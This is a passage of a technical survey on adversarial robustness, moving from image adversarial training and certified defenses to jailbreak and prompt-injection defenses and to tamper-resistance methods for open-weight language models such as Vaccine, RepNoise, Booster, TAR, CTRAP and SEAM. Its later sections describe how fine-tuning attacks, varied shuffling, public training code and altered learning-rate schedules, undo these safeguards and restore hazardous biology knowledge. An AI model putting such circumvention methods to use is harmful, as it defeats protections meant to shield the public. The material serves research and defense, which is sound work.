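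Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so the developer approximates it. For each batch of images, the developer runs a many-step attack on the current model, then updates the weights to reduce the error on the altered images. Because the attacks change with the model, the model can't do well just by learning to handle a fixed set of them. With ten attack steps, each training step takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one, according to *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024).

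Researchers usually test defenses on CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs in ten classes such as "cat" and "truck", and limit the change to each pixel to 8/255. On the RobustBench leaderboard, an ordinarily trained model labels 94.78% of the unaltered test images correctly and none of the attacked ones. Madry and colleagues reported 47.04% accuracy under attack for their model. AutoAttack lowered this to 44.04%, which RobustBench still listed in April 2026. Losing three points in eight years is a very good record, since most other defenses of that period lost nearly all their accuracy under attack once someone tested them properly.

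The table shows the best accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 by the end of each year, according to RobustBench, and the same model's accuracy on unaltered images.

| Year | Under attack | Unaltered images | Main change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2018 | 44.04% | 87.14% | Many-step adversarial training |
| 2019 | 59.53% | 89.69% | Extra unlabeled photographs |
| 2020 | 65.87% | 91.10% | A larger network, with extra photographs |
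| 2021 | 66.56% | 92.23% | Better ways of varying the training images |
| 2022 | 66.56% | 92.23% | No improvement |
| 2023 | 71.07% | 93.27% | 50 million synthetic images and a modified network |
| 2024 | 73.71% | 93.68% | 300 million synthetic images and a larger network |
| 2025 to April 2026 | 73.71% | 93.68% | No new entries |

Every record in the table comes from a form of adversarial training, and most of the gains came from more data and larger networks. Progress on harder datasets has been slower. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the leading model in RobustBench classifies 42.66% of images correctly under attack.

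Adversarial training also makes models less accurate on unaltered images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the 186 robust models on four RobustBench leaderboards with normally trained models. On CIFAR-10 with the 8/255 limit, the robust models were on average 7.6 points less accurate on unaltered images than normally trained models of the same or a similar design. On CIFAR-100 the gap was 17.5 points, or 14.0 when Bunzel counted only exact matches in design. The best normally trained CIFAR-10 model classifies 99.5% of unaltered images correctly. The 2024 record holder classifies 93.68% correctly, so it makes about 13 times as many mistakes.

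### How far more computing would go

Since data and size drove most of the progress, it is natural to ask whether more of both would finish the job. Bartoldson and colleagues trained hundreds of models of different sizes on different amounts of synthetic data, and fitted formulas to the results. In the simplest case, where the synthetic images are as good as real ones, one formula is

error = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

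N is the number of weights in the model and D is the number of training images. A, B, α, β and E are constants estimated from the experiments. The first two terms shrink toward zero as the model and the data grow, leaving E. The fitted formula predicts that accuracy under attack would level off near 90% with unlimited computing power.

Even getting close to that would be impractical with present methods. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 leading AI chips. That is up to a billion times the compute used for their 2024 record, which took more than 10²¹ operations. The estimate is a very long extrapolation, and a better training method would change it. The formulas were still useful at realistic scales. They suggested that earlier researchers had used models too large for their data,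 and a model less than a third the size of the previous leader then beat it with the same training compute.

To find out why accuracy was expected to stop at 90%, three members of the team looked at the 2,629 attacked images that their best model had misclassified. Assuming people would have labeled all the other images correctly, average human accuracy on the whole attacked set would be 90.46%. The attack had made some images unrecognizable and made others look like a different animal or vehicle. The researchers judged 727 of the images invalid because the original label no longer fitted. Excluding those images raises the model's accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%.

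Part of the remaining gap is therefore a fault in the benchmark, since an alteration of 8/255 was supposed to be too small to change what a picture shows. The human estimate comes from only three people, all from the research team, so the exact size of that part is uncertain, and the estimate's close match with the predicted 90% may be partly luck. But even with the invalid images removed, the best model is about 17 points behind people.

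### What a guarantee covers

An attack can show that a model's accuracy is no higher than some figure, but a stronger attack might always push it lower. Certified defenses come with a proof that accuracy can't fall below a certain level, whatever the attacker does within the limit.

The best-known method for large networks is randomized smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter analyzed in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). To label an image, the defender makes many copies, adds random noise to every pixel of each copy, runs an ordinary classifier on all of them, and outputs the most common label. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If the most common label comes up with probability p_A and the runner-up with probability p_B, the output can't change as long as the alteration to the image is smaller than

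R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

The size of an alteration here is its total distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixels. Φ⁻¹(p) converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01,

R = 0.25 × (2.33 − (−2.33)) ≈ 1.16

The proof works because altering an image only shifts the center of the noise. Noisy copies of the altered image overlap heavily with noisy copies of the original, which limits how much any classifier's answers can differ between the two. In the worst case, a shift of size d lowers the leading label's position on the normal curve by d/σ and raises the runner-up's by the same amount. In the example, a shift of 1.16 is 2.33 standard deviations, which brings both labels to a probability of one half. The runner-up could win only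 if the shift were larger. The proof does not depend on how the classifier works or how the attacker searches, so it holds against future attacks too.

The certificate guarantees only that the label won't change, and the label may already be wrong. It also applies only to changes measured by total distance. On a 224 by 224 color image, a change of size 1.16 spread evenly alters each value by about 0.003, less than one of the 255 steps in a pixel's brightness. An attacker who rotates the picture, puts a sticker on the object or changes the lighting usually makes a much larger change. In practice the defender also has to estimate p_A and p_B by running the classifier many times, so there is a small chance that the certificate itself is wrong.

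Raising the noise level σ widens the certified radius only if the classifier can still classify the noisier copies correctly, and with enough noise it can't. Cohen and colleagues certified 49% accuracy on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, against alterations of size up to 0.5.

For some small models, the accuracy guaranteed by other methods of proof is now almost the same as the accuracy that remains under the best attacks. Croce and Hein cite a classifier of handwritten digits with a proven accuracy of at least 93.32% when each pixel can change by 0.3 of its range. AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 93.96%, so the true figure lies between those two numbers. Researchers can settle how robust a model is even when it performs poorly. RobustBench lists a CIFAR-10 model with an equally narrow range, from 32.24% to 32.64%, that labels only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly.

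### Whether small changes were the right problem

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues objected in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) that few real attackers face the limits this research assumed. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign or knock it down. A spammer can rewrite a message completely, as long as it still sells the product. Such attackers have no reason to keep their changes invisible, so a defense against invisible changes does little to stop them. Adversarial training may even help an attacker who is free to pick any photograph, because it increases the number of photographs the model already gets wrong.

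Researchers who study small changes have mostly accepted this and defended the work on other grounds. Croce and colleagues call robustness to small changes necessary but not sufficient, since a model that fails when every pixel moves slightly will also fail against an attacker with more freedom. Carlini and colleagues argued in their 2019 guide that robustness measures something about machine vision that ordinary accuracy misses, because attacks can often reduce models that beat people on ordinary images to random guessing. A precise limit on the changes, such as 8/255, also makes a defender's claim testable.

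These are good reasons to do the research, but they don't make the resulting models secure. Gilmer and colleagues were right that a high leaderboard score is weak evidence that a model is protected from a real attacker.

### What carried over to language models

Much of this experience did not reach the researchers who began defending language models. They mostly worked on jailbreaks and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material, such as a web page or an email, that an AI system reads while doing a task. Many tested their defenses on fixed lists of old attack prompts, or with general attack programs that they ran briefly and did not adapt to the defense.

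In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 such defenses with attacks adapted to each one. The attacks got past all 12, with success rates above 90% for most, although the designers of most of the defenses had reported rates close to zero. The defenses included special instructions to the model, separate filters, checks meant to be hidden from the attacker, and training on examples of attacks. Against one defense that used such training, the attack success rate rose from a reported 2% to 96%. Nasr and colleagues compare this to the early history of adversarial training on images, when training on weak or ready-made attacks failed and only training on attacks recomputed during the process gave lasting robustness.

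No equivalent of AutoAttack existed to catch these failures. Simple programs find adversarial examples far better than people do on images, but people still had the advantage with language models in 2025. Nasr and colleagues held a competition with more than 500 participants. In the cases where they compared the participants with an automated search, the search succeeded 69% of the time and the participants together succeeded every time.

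All 12 defenses were meant to stop harmful inputs, and none of the attacks changed a model's weights. Nasr and colleagues also assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, because they wanted to know whether each defense could be broken, not how much effort that would take. In their view, a defense that can be broken in a day on a cluster of chips isn't secure, which is a stricter standard than tamper resistance. Their results are strong evidence that designers' own tests are unreliable, but they can't be used to estimate how much effort a defense of open weights might add.

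Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that the field's problems are getting harder to define, solve and evaluate. An attack on an image classifier succeeds if the label is wrong and no pixel has changed too much, and a program can check both. With a language model, someone has to decide whether an answer is harmful, often by using another language model, and no natural limit separates a small change to a prompt from a large one. They concede that this may simply be what happens when researchers move from toy problems to real ones, but they reply that the toy problem is still unsolved after ten years of work, so it makes little sense to expect more progress on a vaguer one. They recommend studying narrow, well-defined problems when the goal is scientific understanding.

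They also discuss models designed to resist harmful fine-tuning. The attacker is strictly more powerful here than in the image contest, because they can change the model as well as choose any input. A tester has to search over weights instead of pixels, which often means a thousand times as many dimensions, and has many more settings to get wrong. The image contest is not a direct guide to fine-tuning attacks, because an attacker who could retrain an image classifier would win immediately by teaching it wrong labels. Retraining a language model is an interesting attack only because the attacker wants the model to stay useful.

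Tests of defenses are easier to repeat on open-weight models than on closed ones. A company can change a closed model without telling anyone, and then nobody can repeat an earlier test. Once a designer publishes the protected weights, anyone can attack exactly the same model and check earlier results. Rando and colleagues don't list reproducibility among the problems with fine-tuning defenses.

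## How do the defenses against harmful fine-tuning work?

An attacker needs a retrained model that is both harmful and capable, and a defender can try to prevent either one. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, sorted fifteen defenses on this basis. Twelve are anchoring defenses, which are meant to keep fine-tuning from teaching the model harmful behavior. The other three are self-destruction defenses, which let the model learn the behavior but are meant to make the training ruin its general ability.

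A developer normally finishes a model with safety training that minimizes

L_align(θ) = L_s(θ) + L_c(θ)

Here θ stands for the model's weights. The safety loss, L_s, is the model's average error when the target reply to a harmful request is a refusal. The harmful loss, L_h, is its average error when the target reply to such a request is a full answer. The capability loss, L_c, is its average error on ordinary tasks. Harmful fine-tuning lowers L_h. An anchoring defense is meant to keep L_h high while the attacker trains, and a self-destruction defense is meant to make L_c rise as L_h falls.

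Zloczower and colleagues found that the fifteen defenses, although they look very different, alter the safety training in only four ways, which the researchers call templates.

| Template | What the developer tries to secure | Where the protection ends | Defenses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stable alignment | Refusals survive small changes to the model | Changes larger than those used in training | Vaccine, T-Vaccine, VAA, SAM-unlearning, LoX, AntiDote |
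| Information removal | The model's activations hold nothing useful about harmful text | Harmful text unlike the developer's, or information that the attacker's own data supplies | RepNoise, KT-IPA |
| Look-ahead | The model is still safe, or has become useless, after a simulated attack | Attacks longer than the simulated one, or different from it | MLAC, TAR, Booster, Antibody, CTRAP, KT-IPA |
| Coupling | Learning harmful behavior damages general ability | Training that gets around the link between the two | SEAM, SDD |

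KT-IPA appears twice because it combines two templates. AntiDote would fit the look-ahead row about as well as its current one, because it trains the model against small harmful LoRA additions that a second network generates. Every row has a limit because the developer has to assume something about the attack, and the attacker is free to violate that assumption after release.

### What a developer can build in before release

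Defenses that act during or after harmful fine-tuning can't protect open weights, because an attacker who has downloaded the model can skip them. The survey by Huang and colleagues lists dozens of these defenses. Some freeze the weights that matter most for safety during fine-tuning, and others repair the model afterward, for example by zeroing the weights that seem responsible for harmful answers.

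Among the fifteen, Antibody has a stage of this kind, which gives training examples different weights during the customer's fine-tuning. Only Antibody's first stage, which runs during safety training, could therefore protect an open-weight model.

Vaccine, Booster and CTRAP are applied entirely before release, so a developer could build them into open weights. But they were tested as protection for fine-tuning services, where the provider chooses the training settings. In similar experiments for their survey, Huang and colleagues chose a small learning rate (which controls the size of each change to the weights) partly because it kept fine-tuning from making the model much more harmful. Someone fine-tuning open weights can choose a larger one. The published results for these three defenses are therefore only weak evidence of how well they would protect open weights.

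### Stability under small changes

The first template is a min-max problem like the one behind adversarial training on images:

min_θ [ max_δ L_align(θ + δ) + λ L_c(θ) ], with δ in Δ

δ is a change to the model, and Δ is the set of changes the developer prepares for. They can be changes to the weights or to the activations. The inner maximum finds the change in Δ that does the most damage to the safety training, and the developer chooses weights that keep even that damage small. The number λ sets how much extra importance ordinary ability gets.

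Huang, Hu and Liu (2024) found in *Vaccine* that harmful fine-tuning shifts a model's activations on the harmful requests from its safety training, and shifts them further when the fine-tuning data contains more harmful examples. This happens because fine-tuning adds a matrix V to a layer's weights W, so the layer computes Wx + Vx instead of Wx, and the extra term Vx shifts everything that follows. A model that keeps refusing when any small vector is added to its activations should therefore also keep refusing after some fine-tuning.

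Each step of Vaccine's training takes two passes through the model. The first computes how the error on refusals depends on the activations in every layer, and finds the change to those activations, of total size ρ, that raises the error most. The second applies that change and updates the weights so that the model still refuses.

The tests used the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, which the researchers safety-trained themselves. The simulated customer uploaded 1,000 examples, up to 20% of them harmful. When 5% were harmful, the model gave unsafe answers to 42.8% of new harmful requests with the defense, compared with 52.6% after ordinary safety training. When 20% were harmful, the figures were 56.6% and 60.0%. The defense lowered accuracy on the customer's task by at most 1.8 points and doubled the time safety training took. Increasing ρ from 0.01 to 10 lowered the share of unsafe answers from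 54.4% to 44.2%, but also lowered accuracy on the task from 94.4% to 89.0%.

These gains are modest, and the starting point was poor. Even when all the customer's data was harmless, the model protected by Vaccine gave unsafe answers 42.4% of the time. The experiments therefore can't show whether Vaccine would keep a safe model safe. *Representation Noising* (Rosati, Wehner and colleagues, 2024) tested Vaccine on Llama-2-7b-chat, which Meta had already safety-trained, and used a classifier to score harmfulness from 0 to 1. In the mildest attack, with 1,000 harmful examples, the model scored 0.28 with Vaccine and 0.47 without it. With 10,000 examples, it scored 0.73 with Vaccine and 0.74 without it.

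In the image contest, the attacker and defender both had to follow a limit set by the test, such as 8/255. The size of Δ is only the developer's guess about how far fine-tuning will move the model, and an attacker who keeps training can move it further.

The other methods built on this template mostly change where the developer applies δ. Vaccine needs a lot of memory because it stores activations and gradients for every layer, so *Targeted Vaccine* (2024) introduced *T-Vaccine*, which perturbs only some of them. VAA focuses more on the training examples on which the model currently does worse. SAM-unlearning protects the removal of knowledge, rather than the model's refusals, against small changes to the weights. LoX requires no extra training. It strengthens the main directions of the change that safety training made to the weights.

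### Removing what the model knows about harm

In the second template, the developer tries to leave the attacker nothing to recover:

min_θ [ L_align(θ) − β L_h(θ) + α R(θ; D_h) ]

D_h contains harmful requests with full answers. The minus sign makes training raise the harmful loss. R measures how much usable information the model's activations still hold when it processes D_h, and α and β weight the two terms.

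RepNoise, proposed by Rosati and colleagues, has all three parts. They included R because raising the harmful loss is not enough. Training can raise it by changing the last few layers so that they stop turning harmful content into words, while the earlier layers process that content as before. This is the wrapper that Jain and colleagues found in small models, and a little fine-tuning removes it.

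Their argument for going deeper comes from information theory. Let X be a harmful text, Z the activations it produces in some layer, and Y the model's output. The mutual information I(X; Z) measures how much Z reveals about X. Since the output depends on the text only through the activations,

I(X; Y) ≤ I(X; Z)

If the model's activations Z on harmful text X were pure random noise, the mutual information I(X; Z) would be zero, and later layers would have no information about the text to use. RepNoise therefore trains the model so that its activations on harmful text resemble draws from a normal distribution at each layer.

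An experiment with frozen layers supports the idea that depth matters. When the researchers kept RepNoise from changing layers 20 to 31, near the output, the attacked model's harmfulness score was still only 0.10 in one test. When they kept it from changing the first ten layers, the score was 0.72, almost the same as with no defense.

The main experiment tested RepNoise by fine-tuning Llama-2-7b-chat on 1,000 or 10,000 harmful examples at three learning rates. The undefended model's harmfulness score rose from 0.05 to between 0.47 and 0.74, while the model with RepNoise ended between 0.08 and 0.13. Security Vectors was the only other method that came close, but it did so only in the milder attacks, and it requires the defender to control the fine-tuning. With RepNoise, the model's MMLU score fell only from 46% to 45%, and the model still learned harmless new tasks about as well as the original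 did.

Rosati and colleagues found that larger learning rates with more data still broke RepNoise, as did some attack settings they found through a thorough search. RepNoise did protect against categories of harm withheld from its training, with scores of at most 0.14, but those categories came from the same collection as the rest. Attacks using a different collection of harmful questions could break it. This is a serious problem because RepNoise needs examples that closely match the attacker's, and the researchers think a real defender is unlikely to have them.

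The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) relates these limits to the way Vaccine-like methods help less as the share of harmful data grows. It suggests that defenses applied during safety training may share a weakness against attackers who adapt.

### Training against a simulated attack

Vaccine and RepNoise treat fine-tuning only indirectly. The look-ahead template runs a pretend attack during the developer's own training:

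min_θ [ L_align(θ) + λ R(θ′) ], where θ′ = SimAttack(θ; D_h)

θ′ is the set of weights that the model would have after the simulated attack. R is large if the attacked model lacks the property the developer wants. That property can be continued refusal, a high harmful loss or, in a self-destruction defense, uselessness. Training on the result of other training is a form of meta-learning, which researchers usually use for the opposite purpose, to make a model learn new tasks quickly.

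Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Destructing Models*, developed the idea before the attacks of 2023. Despite the title, theirs is an anchoring defense by the definition used here, since it tries to stop the model from learning the harmful task. They wanted an attacker to gain nothing by starting from the released model. As a formula, they wanted the following difference to be zero or less:

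max_f M(f(θ, D_n)) − max_f M(f(θ_r, D_n))

M is performance on the harmful task, D_n is the attacker's set of n examples, f is any fine-tuning procedure the attacker has the resources to try, and θ_r is a set of random weights. The first term is the best result the attacker can get from the released model, and the second is the best result from an untrained one.

Their method is called meta-learned adversarial censoring (MLAC). In an inner loop, a simulated attacker fine-tunes the model on the harmful task for several steps, using a learning rate that the method also learns. In an outer loop, the developer changes the original weights so that the attacker ends up with a high error, while keeping the error on a wanted task low. On a yes-or-no question, a model with a very high error always gives the wrong answer, so an attacker could just reverse its answers. To close this loophole, the researchers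 let the simulated attacker reverse them too.

The researchers tested MLAC on BERT-tiny, a very small language model. They wanted the model to identify a person's profession from a short biography, but to resist being trained to identify the person's gender after the pronouns had been replaced. The attacker could try 50 combinations of settings and train for up to 1,000 steps, while the simulated attacks in MLAC's training had lasted only 16 steps. The protected model was still no better a starting point for learning to identify gender than random weights, and it kept its ability to identify professions. An older method, equivalent to MLAC with no inner steps, gave no protection.

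The attacker searched over settings, which made this a better test than many later defenses received. But the experiment covered one narrow task on a tiny model, and the researchers had trained the model directly on the only ability they checked afterward. They expected attackers to find ways around some defenses of this kind.

Booster, from Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Booster*, reduces the simulated attack to a single step. Its formula shows clearly how a developer writes an assumed attacker into a loss:

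min_θ { L_align(θ) + λ [ L_h(θ) − L_h(θ′) ] }, where θ′ = θ − α ∇L_h(θ) / ‖∇L_h(θ)‖

The expression for θ′ represents an attacker who starts at the released weights and, using harmful data like the developer's, takes a single step of length α in the direction in which the harmful loss falls fastest. The quantity in square brackets is the attacker's gain from that step.

Suppose the harmful loss is 4.0 and one step lowers it to 3.2. The bracket is 0.8, and with λ = 5 it adds 4 to the total that training minimizes. Training then finds other weights from which one step lowers the harmful loss only from 4.0 to 3.95. The bracket is now 0.05 and adds just 0.25. But the penalty depends only on the first step. If the loss falls by 0.05 per step for the first 20 steps and by 0.4 per step after that, it will reach 1.0 after 25 steps. Booster gives these weights the same low penalty as weights from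 which every step lowers the loss by only 0.05.

For a small α, the bracket is roughly α times the length of the gradient, so Booster in effect trains the gradient to be small at the released weights. Small gradients misled the testers of defensive distillation. Here, though, a flat stretch can help the defender, who wants the attack to take longer. The delay depends on the width of the flat stretch, which a one-step simulation doesn't measure.

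Huang and colleagues tested Booster on Llama 2, Gemma 2 and Qwen 2 models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, mixing harmful examples into a customer's ordinary data. They report average harmful scores up to 17.3% lower than with Vaccine and up to 20.1% lower than with RepNoise, at about the same accuracy on the customer's task. Each step of Booster's training takes three passes through the model.

### The two stages of TAR

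TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance) simulates much longer attacks. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) applied it to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters, mainly to keep attackers from restoring hazardous knowledge about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity.

The first stage removes the knowledge, without yet trying to make the removal last. The researchers' method, Random Mapping, assigns a fixed random vector to each token and trains the model's activations on hazardous text to line up with those vectors. For an activation h and its random vector r, the loss is

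1 − |h · r| / (‖h‖ ‖r‖)

which is zero when the two lie along the same line. A second term preserves the model's predictions on ordinary text. This stage alone brought the WMDP-Bio score down from 70.5% to 27.3%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Fine-tuning attacks then raised it again, to 61.6% on average.

The second stage tries to make the removal resist fine-tuning. It repeats these steps 750 times:

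1. Fine-tune a copy of the current model on hazardous text for 64 steps, as an attacker would.
2. At regular points along the way, for example every fourth step, measure how uncertain the copy's predictions on other hazardous text are, and compute the change to its weights that would make them more uncertain.
3. Add up these changes and apply them to the original model, together with a change that protects its general ability. Throw away the copy.

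In symbols, the stage solves

min_θ { λ_TR · E[ L_TR(attack(θ)) ] + λ_retain · L_retain(θ) }

E is the average over the simulated attacks. L_TR, the tamper-resistance loss, is low when the attacked model is uncertain about hazardous text. L_retain is the model's error on ordinary text plus the squared distance between its activations on that text and those of the first-stage model. The two λs set the balance between L_TR and L_retain.

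As a shortcut in step 3, TAR treats the attack as a fixed shift in the weights, so it applies to the original model whatever change would help the attacked copy. An exact method would calculate how a small change to the original weights alters all 64 steps of the attack, which takes too much computation for a model of this size. TAR also reduces computation by using many points on one attack path, so that a single 64-step run also serves as a set of shorter attacks.

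The measure of uncertainty is entropy, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability of each possible next token. With four tokens at 25% each, the entropy is 1.39. If one token has a probability of 97% and the other three have 1% each, it is 0.17. MLAC had instead pushed the attacker's error as high as possible. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried that, the model learned to make the error enormous for the first few steps of the attack, but it then dropped and stayed low. When they used entropy, the simulated attacker eventually failed throughout the attack.

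They then attacked the finished models with 26 fine-tuning attacks for biology and 24 for each of the other two subjects. The attacks varied in data, learning rate and method, and usually lasted 500 steps. General knowledge in the table is the MMLU score, excluding subjects related to the removed knowledge.

| Hazardous subject | Score without defense | TAR before attacks | TAR after attacks, average | Best of four other defenses after attacks | General knowledge, without defense and with TAR |
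| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biology | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 61.3% | 67.3%, 54.7% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 44.3% | 68.2%, 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 41.3% | 68.2%, 60.7% |

The attacks defeated the other defenses almost completely, so TAR was a large advance by this measure. But it also caused a large loss of general knowledge, averaging 10.6 points. In the biology experiment, more than half of the loss came from the first stage. Lowering λ_TR brought general knowledge back up to 62.5%, but also raised the average score after attacks to 39.9%.

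An average is also a generous way to score a defense, since an attacker needs only one attack that works. If 4 of the 26 biology attacks had fully restored the knowledge and the other 22 had left the score at 28.1%, the average would have been about 34.6%, close to the reported 35.2%. The real results were probably less extreme, but Tamirisa and colleagues say that TAR's protection varied against LoRA-style attacks and some learning rates unlike those in its training. The result would look considerably weaker if scored by the worst case, as Carlini and colleagues recommended for images.

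TAR resisted attacks much longer than the 64 steps it had trained on. In one 1,000-step attack, the attacker's loss never fell below 7, which means the right token got a probability of about one in a thousand. Simulating longer attacks during training also made the protection last longer. But when a 1,000-step attack was repeated five times, changing only the order of the training examples, the runs gave similar results for only about the first 500 steps. The researchers added this finding, and corrected faults in their data and code, after an independent retest of TAR and RepNoise challenged the original claims.

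An earlier version of TAR did badly against a different kind of attack, one with two phases, which raised the biology score to 58.7%. When the researchers added a 64-step version of this attack to the simulations, the score under the full attack reached only 29.7%, and the average over all 26 attacks fell from 44.9% to 35.2%. This is encouraging because developers can patch a known weakness before release. But the protection depended heavily on which attacks the developer had anticipated, and developers can't patch the model after release.

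Ordinary users can still fine-tune a TAR model. Training on economics texts raised its economics score from 59.7% to 64.7%, while its biology score rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%. However, when TAR withstood an attack, the attacked model's general knowledge was also low. That suits the defender, but an innocent user whose data happened to include some blocked material could end up with a damaged model.

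TAR was less effective at preserving refusals. After five fine-tuning attacks, jailbreak prompts succeeded an average of 72.5% of the time against the standard Llama model and 63.9% of the time against the version with TAR. TAR also lowered the model's score on a conversation test from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

### Making harmful training ruin the model

Yi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *CTRAP*, gave a reason for abandoning anchoring. They took two Llama-2-7B models, one protected by RepNoise and one by another method of removing harmful knowledge, and fine-tuned both on 500 harmful examples. The models' loss on harmful data began higher than an unprotected model's, but after 400 steps the difference had almost disappeared. The researchers argued that removing particular knowledge can't work for long, because a model that keeps its general abilities will quickly relearn the harmful behavior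 from the attacker's examples. They concluded that the defense should destroy those abilities, but only if someone trains the model to be harmful.

Their method, CTRAP, belongs to the look-ahead template and simulates one harmful step, much as Booster does:

min_θ { L_align(θ) + λ L_collapse(θ − α ∇L_h(θ)) }

L_collapse is the average of −log p(e) over ordinary conversations, where p(e) is the probability that the model's next token is e, a fixed word such as "error". It is low when the model outputs "error" whatever anyone asks. The developer therefore looks for weights that work normally but break after a step toward harmful behavior. The broken model should answer "error error" when asked for the sum of 1 and 1.

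Yi and colleagues tested CTRAP on models from the Gemma 2, Llama 2 and Qwen 2 families with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacks used 100 to 500 harmful examples, or ordinary data of which up to 25% was harmful. They report that CTRAP protected better than Vaccine, Booster and RepNoise and kept performance on harmless tasks high. But the attacks were small, and the formula targets collapse only after one particular step, so only a longer experiment can show whether the model stays broken as the attacker keeps training.

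The coupling template doesn't simulate an attack. It adds a term that ties the two kinds of learning together:

min_θ [ L_align(θ) + L_couple(θ; D_h, D_c) ]

D_h is again harmful data, and D_c is data from ordinary tasks. In SEAM, the method that *Self-Destructive Language Model* (2025) introduced, the link is between gradients. Let g_h be the gradient of the harmful loss and g_c the gradient of the capability loss. A fine-tuning step of size η on harmful data moves the weights by −η g_h, which changes the capability loss by about

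−η g_h · g_c = −η ‖g_h‖ ‖g_c‖ cos φ

where φ is the angle between the two gradients. SEAM trains cos φ toward −1, so that the gradients point in opposite directions and the change is positive. With η = 0.01 and gradients of length 2 and 3, one step lowers the harmful loss by about 0.04 and raises the capability loss by 0.06.

A short attack might stop before it had done much damage to the model, so SEAM also raises the model's loss on harmful data in advance, which forces the attacker to take more training steps. The paper reports that attempts to undo the safety training substantially degraded the model's general performance.

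The arithmetic holds only near the released weights, because both gradients change as fine-tuning changes the weights. It also requires the two gradients to be nearly opposite. Unless they point in exactly opposite directions, some small step will lower both losses, and an attacker who trains for ability as well as harm is looking for such a step.

SDD links harmful fine-tuning to a loss of general ability through its training examples. A developer fine-tunes the model to respond to harmful requests with fluent, high-quality, but unrelated answers. A question about making a weapon might get good advice on growing tomatoes. To get harmful answers, an attacker has to undo this training. According to *SDD* (2025), doing so markedly reduces the model's general ability, while people who fine-tune it for harmless purposes notice no difference. The link is looser than in SEAM because SDD's training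 doesn't directly measure whether learning harmful answers lowers ability.

A self-destruction defense also has to work more than once, because an attacker who ruins one copy of the model can try again on another with different data or settings. The defense adds lasting protection only if nearly every affordable way of training the model toward harm ruins the model, or if finding the exceptions takes a lot of work.

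## What happened when two leading defenses were tested again?

Both defenses failed when Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) made small changes to the designers' tests. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* retested RepNoise, which pushes a model's activations on harmful text toward random noise, and TAR, which trains a model against simulated fine-tuning attacks. The paper holds much the same place in this field as *Obfuscated Gradients* does in the image contest. Its ten authors included both attackers and defenders. Qi had led the 2023 attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo, Nicholas Carlini had helped break many image defenses, and Peter Henderson had led the work on MLAC.

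The researchers picked RepNoise and TAR because the designers of both had stated a threat model and described where their defense might fail. They attacked the weights the designers had published and used only fine-tuning, since neither team claimed its defense would resist anything else. They also checked with both teams that they had reproduced the methods correctly. For TAR, they tested only the biology version, which its designers released twice. Unless noted, the results below are for the second release, which the designers asked them to use.

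### The same attack, run five times

Fine-tuning normally shuffles the training examples, and a different order produces a somewhat different model. RepNoise's designers had turned shuffling off, so each of their attacks gave the same result every time. Qi and colleagues turned it on, changed nothing else, and ran each attack five times. The published scores fell within the range they got, so the original report was accurate but incomplete. At two of the three learning rates, the worst of the five runs left the protected model almost as harmful as an attacked Llama-2-7B-Chat with no defense.

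They did the same with three of the attacks from the TAR paper. TAR's designers had reported that two of these failed completely and that the third raised the WMDP-Bio score to about 45%. Each attack's results varied widely over five runs, and its best run scored above 60%. The TAR model scores about 25% before any attack, and the same Llama model without TAR scores about 70%.

An attacker can repeat the attack and keep the best result. If one run succeeds with probability p, and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one success in n runs is

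1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.2, the attacker has a 67% chance of at least one success in five runs and an 89% chance in ten. On average, the attacker needs 1/p = 5 runs to succeed. A defense that defeats four runs out of five therefore makes the attack take about five times as much compute, which is a small obstacle when each run takes little.

A separate study, *Exploring Fine-Tuning Techniques for Removing Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Zhang, 2025), found the same inconsistency. Models with TAR were harder to tamper with than models without safeguards, but the same attack succeeded from some random starting points and failed from others.

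TAR's designers, Tamirisa and colleagues, later found a fault that helps explain why their own tests had missed this. They had set different random orders for training and testing, but a standard software component overrode their settings with its own. As a result, every order in the test attacks had also come up in the simulated attacks during TAR's training.

### Other small changes to the test

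Qi and colleagues next replaced the designers' own training programs with a widely used public one, keeping the data and main settings the same. Attacks on RepNoise became more consistent and left the model as harmful as one without the defense. Attacks on TAR also became more reliable. The public program differed from the designers' programs in minor ways, such as which parts of an example count toward the loss. A designer who writes a new program to attack their own defense may therefore get a weak attack without noticing.

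The third change was to the learning-rate schedule, which sets how the size of the updates varies during training. One of the original attacks on TAR sometimes failed. When Qi and colleagues made the updates smaller at the start and shrank them again toward the end, the attack largely restored the biology score every time. The TAR paper had tested many settings, but not this schedule.

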